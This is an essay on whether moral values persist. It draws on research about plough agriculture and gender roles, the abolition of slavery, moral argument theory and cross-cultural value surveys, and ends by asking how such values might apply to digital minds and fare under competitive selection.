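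In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that differences in gender roles came from differences in farming tools. Women could do much of the work where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks. Pulling a plough, or controlling the animal that pulls it, takes grip and upper-body strength, and is hard to do while minding a child. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. Men therefore worked in the fields and women around the house, and people came to believe that the home was a woman's natural place. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested whether this belief persisted after people stopped farming.

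Alesina and colleagues began with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with information on the plough, 159 used it. Women in those groups did less of the farm work relative to men than in the others, by almost one point on a five-point scale. The researchers then matched the groups to the languages people speak today, and estimated what share of each country's population had ancestors who used ploughs.

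Female labour-force participation in 2000 was an estimated 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors had farmed with the plough than in one where nobody's had. The average rate across countries was about 51 percent. The estimate adjusts for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. Women in countries with more plough ancestry also owned fewer firms and held fewer seats in parliament. The gap in participation is large, but plough ancestry accounted for only 6 percent of the variation between countries, which differ for many other reasons.

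Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the ancestral land could grow. Ploughs are more useful for wheat, barley and rye than for sorghum and millet, because farmers growing the first three have to prepare a lot of land quickly. If the choice of crop affected later gender roles only by leading people to adopt the plough, the plough's effect on women's participation is even larger, at about 22 points. That assumption looks doubtful, because land suited to sorghum and millet had no clear link with plough adoption but is associated with much higher female participation today. Something else about those places probably matters too.

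To test whether the plough left a lasting belief or only shaped laws and industries, Alesina and colleagues studied the daughters of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws but whose families came from different countries. In the United States, daughters of immigrants from countries where everyone's ancestors used the plough were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than daughters of immigrants from countries where no one's ancestors did. The gap was wider when both parents came from the same country, as one would expect if families pass the belief on.

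Four points is only about a third of the gap between countries. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because emigrants are not typical of the countries they left. But the difference suggests that much of the effect depends on the laws and jobs around people, and weakens when they move away.

Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. In the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries, residents of districts where more people had plough-using ancestors were somewhat more likely to agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. But women in those districts were no less likely to work. In census data from eight countries, which recorded each woman's ethnicity, women with plough-using ancestors were about 4 percentage points less likely to work.

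These results support part of each side's view of future values. The plough seems to have changed a belief about women, and the belief survived among people who had never used one. Alesina and colleagues suggest several reasons such a belief might last. A society may write it into law, or specialise in industries that mostly employ men. People may also keep old rules of thumb because thinking everything through again takes effort.

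But persistence in these studies means that differences between societies last, even if all the societies change greatly. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25 percent in 1950 to 46 percent in 1970, a much bigger change than the 12.4 points associated with the plough. If participation had risen by the same amount everywhere, every country would have kept its rank and the plough would still predict which countries had higher participation, even though people's ideas about a woman's place had changed radically.

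### When tradition is worth keeping

People often benefit from customs they do not understand. In many parts of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash. This helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease of people who live mainly on maize. Nobody knew that when the custom arose, and a cook who skipped the step because it seemed pointless would have put her family at risk. But a custom that suits one set of conditions may be useless or harmful in another, so whether to trust a tradition depends on how much conditions have changed since it formed.

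Giuliano and Nunn's *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) sets out a simple model of this trade-off, based on earlier work in anthropology. Each generation chooses between two actions, only one of which suits present conditions. The right action gains *b* and the wrong one loses *b*. Some people give up *c*, which is smaller than *b*, to find out which action is right, so they always end up with *b* − *c*. Traditionalists give up nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability *p*, after which each action is equally likely to be the right one.

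A traditionalist acts correctly if there has been no shock since someone in the chain of copying last worked out the answer. Otherwise, her action is no better than a coin toss and earns nothing on average. Let *x* be the share of traditionalists. The chance that she copies someone who worked it out, and that no shock follows, is (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*). The chance that she copies a traditionalist who copied such a person, with no shock in either generation, is *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*)², and so on back through the generations. Summing the series gives an average payoff of *b*(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *p*)). This falls as *x* rises, because fewer people check whether the old ways still work.

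In the model, people with higher payoffs have more children, so the population settles where both types do equally well. The share of traditionalists is (*c* − *pb*) / (*c*(1 − *p*)), or zero once *p* reaches *c*/*b*. For example, with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4, 83 percent of people follow tradition if the chance of a shock is 10 percent per generation. The share falls to 36 percent if the chance is 30 percent, and to zero if it is 40 percent.

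Everyone in this model wants the same payoff, and only the best way of getting it changes. The model therefore explains why people keep or drop instrumental values. It gives no reason to think that parents in a fast-changing world would stop caring about their children's health, although they might stop trusting their grandmothers' advice about it.

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn used climate, which people could not significantly affect before 1900. For each place, they calculated the average temperature in each of the seventy twenty-year generations from 500 to 1900, then measured how much those averages varied. The World Values Survey asks people how closely they resemble someone who thinks it important to follow customs handed down by religion or family, and they scored the answers from 1 to 6, with 6 the closest. Across 74 countries, where the climate of people's ancestors had been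 one standard deviation more unstable, the average score was 0.2 points lower, or 36 percent of a standard deviation. Between ethnic groups in the same country, the difference was only about 5 percent of a standard deviation.

They also checked whether customs lasted longer where the ancestral climate had been stable. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, each extra percentage point of female labour-force participation in 1970 predicted an extra 0.66 points in 2012. In the country with the least stable, the 1970 level did not predict the 2012 level. Children of immigrants to the United States were also less likely to speak their traditional language at home if their ancestors' climate had been unstable.

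Part of this evidence is in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the article's description of its individual-level analyses with the code and found major discrepancies. When they corrected the code to match the text, the estimated effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn replied the same year in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, and a published corrigendum has dealt with some of the discrepancies. In the version of their replication published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2026, Bertoli and colleagues conclude more mildly that the relationship is "more nuanced", but say that several problems remain. They did not re-examine the comparison between countries, but that comparison has few cases, and countries differ in many ways besides their ancestral climates.

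The model's logic is more convincing than the evidence for it. If the model is right, advocates should expect customs to be less durable as change speeds up. In Hanson's fast-growing economy of brain emulations, last year's customs might be a poor guide for a new mind, and a campaign that taught people a rule suited only to present conditions would have a low pass-through.

### Antisemitism in German towns

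Some attitudes survive even when almost everything around them changes. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) that violence against Jews in the 1920s was more likely in these towns than in others, and that more people there voted for the Nazi Party. Many towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century and then had few or none for hundreds of years. Parents presumably passed the hostility on to children who had never met a Jew.

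This still fits the mechanism. Hating people who lived somewhere else did the townspeople very little harm, so they had little reason to stop. As Giuliano and Nunn point out, Voigtländer and Voth found that the attitude persisted less in towns that were economically dynamic or open to trade. Conditions changed more in those towns, and hostility to outsiders was probably bad for business.

The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), raised a statistical problem with this line of research. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. A hundred towns in ten clusters of similar towns may carry little more information than ten towns, but researchers who treat them as a hundred separate cases will find chance patterns statistically significant. Kelly replaced the supposed historical cause in more than two dozen published studies with randomly generated geographical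 patterns. The random patterns often predicted the modern outcome better than the real history did.

The plough study is partly protected against this. Alesina and colleagues got similar results when they left out Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, and their census analysis compared women living in the same district. Another problem is that researchers look for old attitudes that have survived, and few would write a paper about a medieval prejudice that vanished. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri, on the island of Manus, and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, where people gave up their traditional practices for European ones within a single generation. Some attitudes evidently last for centuries, but nobody knows what proportion do.

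### Did economics end slavery?

For most of history, people in most large societies accepted slavery. Between 1777 and 1888, nearly every government in Europe and the Americas outlawed it. If changed circumstances were enough to explain this, they could probably explain almost any moral change.

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped finance Britain's industrial revolution, but that the Caribbean plantations declined after American independence. Manufacturers who wanted free trade came to resent the protected price of West Indian sugar. On this view, humanitarian campaigners won because powerful people no longer needed slavery. Morris's theory implies something similar, since he thinks fossil-fuel economies do better with free workers.

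Later research has weakened the claim that British slavery was dying anyway. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher showed that the slave colonies were still a valuable and growing part of British trade when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Parliament voted in 1833 to free most of the empire's slaves, it agreed to pay their owners £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending. In the United States, industry made slavery more profitable because English mills bought southern cotton. The number of enslaved people there rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

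Circumstances may still have helped in a weaker way. Britain was rich enough to pay for abolition, most of its people did not own plantations, and campaigners could organise petitions, pamphlets and sugar boycotts. These conditions explain how abolition became feasible, but not why so many people wanted it. The Netherlands was also rich and commercial, yet no comparable mass movement arose there, and the Dutch did not free the people they enslaved in the Caribbean until 1863.

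The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that history could quite easily have gone another way and slavery might not have been abolished. He gives much of the credit for abolition to a small number of eighteenth-century Quakers. One of them, Benjamin Lay, spattered slave owners at a meeting by stabbing a hollowed-out book full of red juice. The cause spread to Britain, which later used its navy and diplomacy to press other countries to abolish slavery. If many of the dozens of governments that did so were responding to the same campaign, their decisions don't show that they would have abolished slavery without it. Industrialisation doesn't rule out slavery, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labour on a huge scale.

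The arguments against slavery were also very old. Danaher cites a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* as evidence that people contested slavery even then, so for two thousand years the idea alone was not enough to end it. Either conditions had to change or someone had to organise a movement. Both happened in eighteenth-century Britain, which makes their effects hard to separate.

MacAskill's case has weak points too. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves through a revolution that began in 1791. A few Quakers could hardly have caused all of this, and if the British campaign had failed in 1807, another might have succeeded in 1850. On the other hand, France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it eight years later, so abolition could be reversed. The historical evidence that abolition could have come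 decades later is stronger than the evidence that it might never have come.

New conditions have also pushed values in the opposite direction. Giuliano and Nunn mention a group of Puritans who settled on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century, abandoned their traditional values, and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. The Quakers' example alone would therefore give too favorable a picture of how changed circumstances affect people's values.

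The campaign to abolish slavery is probably the best evidence that a small group can help change a value for centuries. But people study it because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary campaign's effect lasts.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

Technology can also raise moral questions that nobody needed to ask before. Before the 1950s, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and the heart stopped minutes later, so doctors had little reason to decide which of these events was death. Once mechanical ventilators could supply oxygen to a patient whose brain no longer worked at all, the heart might keep beating for days or longer. Doctors then had to decide whether switching off the ventilator would kill the patient and, after human heart transplants began in 1967, whether removing the heart would do so.

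In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating patients in an irreversible coma as dead. It argued that their care burdened families and hospitals, and that the older definition of death could cause controversy when surgeons needed organs. Most countries later accepted some form of brain death. People still believed it was wrong to kill one patient to save another, but they had changed their minds about who was alive, at least partly because the older definition had come to cause such problems.

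Some people never accepted the new definition of death. In 2013 doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead after tests on her brain. Her family believed she was alive and moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows a religious objection to brain death. Although she was legally dead in California, she remained legally alive in New Jersey until her heart stopped in 2018.

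## Which concerns pass and which values last

Some people still dispute the definition of death, but other disputes have disappeared. Free silver was the main issue in the 1896 US presidential election, yet few Americans today could say what it was.

Congress ended the free coinage of silver in 1873, and the dollar came to depend on gold. The supply of gold grew more slowly than the economy, so prices fell for about twenty years, which hurt anyone in debt. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for a dollar a bushel could repay the loan with 1,000 bushels. If wheat fell to 50 cents before the loan came due, he needed 2,000 bushels to repay the same loan. Many farmers wanted the mint to coin all the silver people brought in, at a fixed rate of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold, because more money in circulation would raise prices. Their candidate, William Jennings Bryan, accused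 his opponents of crucifying mankind on a cross of gold, but he lost. Then miners in South Africa and the Klondike produced much more gold, prices rose, and people stopped arguing about silver.

Both sides thought they were defending fairness. Silver's supporters thought it unfair for a lender to profit from a fall in prices that ruined the borrower. Gold's supporters thought it dishonest to borrow good dollars and repay cheap ones. Americans carried both complaints into later disputes. In 1916 Congress set up federal land banks to lend to farmers, and in 1933 it cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, which many creditors considered theft. People still argue about who loses from inflation. The institutions have changed, but Bryan would recognize the conflict between borrowers and lenders in a present-day argument about interest rates and would soon take a side.

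Many supporters of Prohibition wanted to protect women and children from men who spent their wages on alcohol and came home violent. The ban on making and selling alcohol took effect in 1920, and Americans repealed it in 1933, largely because they disliked the smuggling and gang violence that came with it. Most of them still cared about battered wives, and later campaigners acted on the same concern by opening shelters and pressing for laws against domestic violence.

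An issue can also fade because the value behind it has weakened. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that unmarried couples scandalised Swedes when they began living together in the mid-1800s, mainly in Stockholm. Swedish couples now usually live together for years before they marry, if they marry at all. Some of the old disapproval probably came from concern for abandoned mothers and their children, which Swedes still have. But it is hard to name a current Swedish dispute that reflects the old concern for sexual purity. The end of a dispute therefore doesn't by itself show whether the value behind it has died out or now applies to other issues.

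### Issues, norms, values and needs

We can separate what people care about into four layers. Whether the mint should coin silver was a public issue. Behind it was the norm, or rule that people expect one another to follow, that a borrower should repay what he borrowed plus the agreed interest. Behind the norm was a value, fairness. People probably care about fairness because of their needs and dispositions. Farmers needed food and a secure home, and people tend to get angry when they think someone is cheating them.

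Needs and dispositions are not values. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it, and anger at cheats can lead people to set up courts or start feuds. So even if needs and dispositions never changed, people could still come to hold very different values.

A value can be fundamental, in that it explains most of a person's other commitments, and still not last. Honour was as fundamental as anything an eighteenth-century English gentleman believed. It explained why he fought duels, why he paid his gambling debts before his tailor's bill, and why nobody could safely call him a liar. By the 1850s duelling had all but disappeared in England, and few of his great-grandchildren would have risked death over an insult.

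The Jewish rule against eating pork, by contrast, has lasted for well over two thousand years without being fundamental. It explains few other commitments, and those who keep it mostly do so for the sake of something else, such as obedience to God or membership of a people. So a campaigner who shows that her cause rests on a fundamental value has explained why she cares about it, but hasn't shown that anyone will care about it in five hundred years.

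### Which opinions spread

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed, in their moral argument theory, that opinions on particular issues change because some values stay the same. If they are right, a trend in opinion doesn't have to mean that underlying values are changing, so it isn't necessarily bad news for anyone who hopes present values will last.

The theory divides moral arguments into "individualizing" ones, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and "binding" ones, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. Eriksson and Strimling assume that almost everyone responds to individualizing arguments, and that moral conservatives respond equally to binding ones while moral liberals don't respond to them. On any issue, one side is easier to defend with individualizing arguments, and that side has the "argument advantage". Supporters of gay marriage, for example, mostly appeal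 to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority.

Suppose a town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group supports gay marriage. Everyone hears one argument from a random resident. Of the 500 liberals who oppose gay marriage, 250 hear an argument for it, and if it persuades one in ten, 25 switch. Of the 500 liberals who support it, 250 hear an argument against it, but the argument appeals to things they care little about, so perhaps only 10 switch. Support among liberals rises to 515. Conservatives find both arguments equally convincing, so 25 switch each way and their support stays at 500. In the next round, slightly more than half the town supports gay marriage, so conservatives hear slightly more arguments for it and their support starts to rise too.

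Strimling and colleagues write this as two equations. Let *q* be the share of liberals, and *l* and *c* the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. Let *d* be the chance of hearing an argument in each round, *s* the chance that someone who disagrees switches after hearing an argument they care about, and *a* the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1. A liberal who hears an argument for the weaker side switches with probability (1 − *a*)*s*. Support among conservatives then changes by *dsq*(*l* − *c*) per round, so conservatives move only because liberals have moved first. Support among liberals changes by *ds*[*a*(1 − *l*)(*ql* + (1 − *q*)*c*) − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)(*l* − *c*)]. The first term is the gain from the better argument, and the second is the loss caused by conservatives who still disagree. In the town above, *q* is 0.5, *d* is 1, *s* is 0.1 and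 *a* is 0.6.

Nobody in this town comes to care more about fairness or less about purity, and the technology and the economy stay the same. Opinion changes because people keep applying the same values to an issue on which those values favour one side.

In 2019, Strimling and other researchers tested the theory on American polls covering 74 issues. Opinions more strongly linked to harm and fairness gained support faster, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Strimling explains there that views on gay rights changed quickly because the arguments on one side were mainly about fairness, while views on euthanasia changed more slowly because both sides had powerful arguments.

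The 2025 study extended the test to 94 societies and 33 issues. The researchers asked 965 people in Greece and the United States how well each kind of argument supported each side of an issue. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical answers. A side's argument advantage is the average rating of its individualizing arguments minus the average for the other side. The researchers then used two large international surveys to estimate how opinion on each issue had moved since the 1980s.

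In a preregistered analysis (one whose plan is published in advance), argument advantage correlated with opinion change at 0.87 across ten issues in one survey and 0.54 across fifteen in the other. With all the data, the correlation was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest. Among people with a definite view, the odds of accepting it rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, enough to take a country from 30 percent acceptance to about 45 percent in ten years. Positions with an advantage in binding arguments tended to lose support.

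These are strong results for social science, but the exceptions matter more for the far future. The clearest exception was support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens. This opinion had one of the largest argument advantages, at 0.47, yet the odds of supporting it fell by about a fifth per decade. Approval of parents beating their children rose slightly, although the individualizing arguments were against it. Many people presumably accept that fairness matters but deny that they owe it to immigrants. Disputes about digital minds are likely to take the same form, because people will first have to decide whether such minds can have a claim to fairness.

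Explaining past trends is also easier than predicting new ones. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson published forecasts before the next wave of an American survey came out. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68 percent of 60 opinions, where guessing would get half. They missed by about 5.4 percentage points on a typical issue, compared with 5.7 for predicting no change. They did no better than extending past trends, and they explained 13 percent of the variation in how much opinions changed.

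Outside events disrupted the test. The pandemic forced the survey online and cut its response rate from 60 percent to 17, and the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol suddenly shifted some opinions. When the researchers excluded 14 opinions connected with those events, they predicted the direction of change correctly 76 percent of the time and explained 39 percent of the variation, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. The theory should work better over longer periods, as sudden shocks fade and small pressures add up. It did when they used data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018. The typical error was about 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for predicting no change. But eight years is a short time, and the longest forecasts they published run only to 2030.

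### Do arguments cause the change?

A correlation between arguments and trends does not show that the arguments changed people's minds. Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates on women's bodily autonomy, according to PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*. If people choose a side first and look for a respectable argument afterwards, the arguments may not be what changes opinion. Strimling and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their scores for argument advantage are almost the same whether they come from people who agree with an opinion or people who reject it.

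Experiments are a better way to settle this, but earlier ones gave mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling reports that appeals to care and fairness could persuade people on either side, but conservative appeals worked mainly on people who were already conservative. Jansson and Strimling also note that American opinion changed too fast to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones, so many individuals must have changed their minds.

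If the theory is right, people who argue more should also have moved further, at least among liberals. In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who often discussed politics held more liberal moral opinions than liberals who seldom did, based on two American surveys with about 22,000 respondents in total. Among conservatives, opinions varied little with how often people discussed politics. This fits the theory, but people with strong opinions may simply talk about politics more.

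Measurements outside the West are less reliable. Strimling and colleagues estimated how liberal each society was using versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity matter to them. In 2020, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested the questionnaire in 27 countries and could not reproduce the five-part structure its designers had proposed. The same score may therefore reflect different moral views in different countries. The finding about which opinions spread is less affected by this problem than the finding that they spread faster in liberal societies, which was only just statistically significant.

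The mechanism also depends on people being free to argue. The preregistered analysis excluded societies with severe limits on the press, and Strimling says in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective* that effective arguments move opinion only if people are discussing the question. Rulers could stop the process if they were able to stop discussion or design minds that did not respond to fairness. The theory assumes the appeal of harm and fairness, so it cannot predict whether that appeal will last.

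### What people in different societies share

Researchers study whether values last by comparing societies, because no surveys go back thousands of years. If people with very different histories and ways of life value the same things, those values have probably already survived a good deal of change.

In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi looked for agreement across cultures about which values matter most. They surveyed representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, teachers in 56 and students in 54. They asked people to rate values as guiding principles in their lives, and grouped the values into ten types. In most places people ranked benevolence (the welfare of those close to them), self-direction and universalism highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or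 more with the average ranking.

People may give the answers that sound best, and teachers in different countries probably resemble each other more than farmers do. But Ronald Fischer and Schwartz analysed several larger datasets in 2011 and again found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Countries differed systematically mainly in how much they valued conformity.

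In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues used ethnographies of 60 societies, rather than questionnaires, to look for moral judgments on seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Many of the societies were small and far from modern cities. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he feared no one. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies with a computer search for words connected with each behaviour, and again found most of the seven in most societies.

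This is probably the best evidence that some norms arise almost wherever humans live together. But the records did not mention all seven in every society, and Curry and colleagues searched only for these seven, so they could not tell how much of each society's morality lay outside them. A society that praised bravery and helping one's group might have praised them most in men who raided a neighboring village.

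Some differences also seem to go deeper than the choice of whom to help. Danaher cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan's point that Buddhist communities usually deny or play down the value of the individual self and of righteous anger, while Western liberal communities embrace both. A Buddhist and a liberal could agree with everything on Curry's list and still disagree about whether a good person would ever be furious at an injustice.

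Countries have also moved further apart on many moral questions. Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey repeatedly asked people in 76 countries a set of 40 questions about values, and the countries' average answers diverged on 27 of them. The spread of national averages grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality can be justified and by 61 percent on euthanasia. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

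Moral argument theory can explain some of this divergence. If two countries are moving the same way at different speeds, the gap between them widens until few people in the faster one are left to persuade. The divergence slowed in the later surveys, as this predicts. But the theory cannot easily explain why some countries moved in opposite directions, as Australia and Pakistan did on obedience. Average opinion in Asia and Africa also hardly moved on the questions where countries diverged most. Strimling and colleagues tested whether societies share a direction by randomly splitting them into two groups, 300 times, and comparing the average trends. The two trends were always similar, but each group would have included both Western and non-Western countries, so the trends could be similar even if most of the movement happened in Western countries.

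The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish values from norms and public issues. Schwartz and Bardi asked about values such as helpfulness and freedom. The World Values Survey mostly covered divorce, abortion and other specific practices, which are closer to the latter. People could agree on values and still grow apart in their views of specific practices. But if Australians and Pakistanis can share a ranking of values and disagree more and more about what to do, the shared ranking does little to determine which actions they think are right.

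### The objection from abstraction

Critics can say that values look permanent only because we describe them so abstractly. People have praised loyalty throughout recorded history, for example, but they have owed it to clan chiefs, kings, churches, nations, trade unions and football clubs. Robert E. Lee and George Thomas, both Virginians in the United States Army, valued loyalty but took opposite sides in the Civil War. When Virginia left the Union in 1861, Lee resigned because he would not fight his own state, while Thomas stayed in the army and fought for the Union throughout the war.

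An abstract value like loyalty lasts through every change in whom people are loyal to because it does not specify anyone. For the same reason, neither Lee nor Thomas could have used it to decide what to do. A forecast that people in the year 5000 will value loyalty might be correct even if we would find their world monstrous.

Concern about harm has the same weakness, because even if we knew that later generations would care about harm, we would not know whom they would protect. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) presents twelve studies on political disagreement about who is especially vulnerable. Emily Kubin, one of the researchers, explains in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that people across the political spectrum care about harm but see it in different places. On this account, people can argue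 bitterly about policing even though they all want to protect victims.

The objection holds for slogans, but not for every general value. Lee and Thomas disagreed about which loyalty came first, but either would have despised an officer who changed sides for money, so the value they shared did rule something out. "A lender should not profit from a fall in prices that ruins the borrower" is much more general than free silver, but it still implies that a government should do one thing rather than another. The claim that values last is worth making only about values more specific than "be fair" and more general than "coin silver at sixteen to one", and evidence that the most abstract values last is not evidence that more specific ones do.

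A fair objection is that values in the middle of the range have changed the most. Honour and chastity were both specific enough to guide people, and both lost much of their influence in the West within a few generations. The surveys do not rule this out. They show that broad values such as benevolence are common, but not how long a description of a value lasts once it is specific enough to act on.

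### Only humans so far

These studies covered only humans, who are born helpless, depend on relatives for years, feel pain and eventually die. Humans can usually hurt one another, so even the strong have some reason to keep the peace. If these facts explain why people everywhere praise being kind to relatives and returning favours, the findings may not extend to minds that lack parents and can make backup copies of themselves.

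Curry's theory gives some reason to think part of the list would carry over to digital minds. He and his colleagues treat morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, which they describe with game theory. Two digital minds that gain from trading but could cheat each other have the same reason as two villagers to keep track of who keeps promises. But a rule about helping relatives wouldn't apply to minds that have none, and a mind has little reason to return the favours of someone who can never help or harm it again. Even if the theory is correct, it predicts the norms of minds that need each other, and digital minds might not need humans.

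Humans might also keep their values without applying them to new kinds of mind. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay on whether humanity's expansion into space would be good, Jacy (2022) observes that past moral progress has mostly concerned a narrow range of beings and might not extend to farmed animals or digital minds. He thinks small, strange minds without political power will probably be numerous in the long-term future, and that people have shown very little concern for them. The history of opinion on gay rights is weak evidence about such minds, because gay people could argue for themselves, vote, and come out to their parents.

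### Restating a concern

One way to test whether a present concern could matter in the far future is to restate it without mentioning today's technology, institutions or beneficiaries, and then ask whether what remains would still guide a choice.

Free silver passes in a limited way. In a society without silver or a mint, the demand becomes "money should not gain so much value that borrowers have to repay far more than they borrowed", which would guide anyone who designs a currency. If future societies have no money, it becomes "an accident that neither side foresaw should not ruin one party to a bargain and enrich the other". This is vaguer, but a judge could still use it. "Bargains should be fair" would be too general, because Bryan and his opponents both believed that.

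The test works less well on a concern that cannot be separated from its beneficiary. Suppose a man wants his village to keep its dialect. If he cares about linguistic diversity, part of his concern still applies after the village is gone. If he loves only that dialect, his concern is not foolish, but he has no reason to expect it to apply to a world without the village.

A concern that passes the test could apply in the far future, but perhaps nobody will hold it by then. Passing also doesn't show that working on the present issue will help the underlying value survive. The test only removes concerns that wouldn't apply in the far future even if everyone still shared them.

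An American hen in a conventional cage, for example, often has less floor space than a sheet of letter paper, and she cannot spread her wings, build a nest or bathe in dust. Cage-free egg campaigners oppose this for several reasons, which they seldom need to separate because all of them count against the cage. In a future without cages, supermarkets or hens, some of those reasons would still apply and others would not.

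One concern about farmed hens is that they suffer. Restated as "do not make a being suffer to save a little money", it would clearly guide the owner of a computer who could run minds more cheaply if they were in pain. Another concern is that hens cannot behave naturally. This is harder to restate, since a newly designed mind has no natural way of life. Campaigners might substitute "let each being do what it most wants to do", but engineers could satisfy that by giving the mind very modest wants. Some campaigners object instead that people are using their power over animals that cannot refuse. Restated as "do not reshape those in your power to make them easier to use", this concern would still guide choices, and it could condemn a farm or a computer on which nobody suffered.

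The philosopher Paul Thompson has described a real version of this problem. Blind hens seem to mind crowding less than sighted hens, so a farmer might reduce suffering by breeding only blind ones. A campaigner who cares only about suffering should be willing to consider this. Most people find the idea repugnant. If she does too, she cares about something besides suffering, and she would probably also object to an owner who edited a digital mind until it enjoyed its confinement.

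## Whether competition will decide which values survive

An owner who edits digital minds until they enjoy their confinement may earn more than an owner who refuses to. She can spend the extra money on more computers, and her heirs can do the same if they run the business as she did. After enough time, owners like her could own most of the world's computers, even if nobody persuaded the other owners that such editing is acceptable.

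Competition can select among values only if people (or firms, or minds) differ in their values, their successors mostly inherit those values, and the values affect how fast their holders multiply or expand. If these conditions hold for long enough, the most common values will be ones that help their holders expand, whether or not they are good in any other way.

A value can spread through almost an entire population even if its holders multiply only slightly faster than everyone else. For example, 1 percent of a population might hold a value and multiply 1 percent faster per generation than the rest. If *p* is their share and *s* their advantage, the ratio of holders to non-holders, *p* / (1 − *p*), grows by a factor of (1 + *s*)ᵗ in *t* generations. After 100 generations the factor is 2.7, and holders still make up less than 3 percent of the population. After 1,000 generations it is about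 21,000, and they make up more than 99 percent. A thousand human generations take about 25,000 years, but digital minds that copied themselves once a week would complete that many in less than twenty years.

The result depends heavily on how reliably children inherit their parents' values. If 2 percent of the faster type's children switch to the other value in each generation and nobody switches back, the faster type loses more people than its larger families add, so its share shrinks. If half a percent switch, its share levels off at about half the population. Human children probably depart from their parents' values far more often than that, so a 1 percent advantage in family size may do little to spread a value. Digital minds could pass on their values much more faithfully by copying themselves.

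Selection between societies has already changed how nearly everyone lives. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of farming, which fed more people from the same land than foraging did. When growing populations fought over land, farmers tended to win, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if given the choice. If Ian Morris is right that farming societies rewarded people for accepting that lords should rule and wives should obey, those values spread along with farming. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad.

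### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson predicts what people will value if selection continues for long enough. Evolution favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants. Humans do so only roughly, because they inherited separate desires that led to children in their ancestors' conditions. Couples who use contraception, for example, satisfy their desire for sex without having a child. A mind that wanted descendants as such would notice the difference, and could work out how to have them in conditions its ancestors never faced. Hanson therefore expects our distant descendants, biological or artificial, to know that they "simply value more descendants". He considers this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

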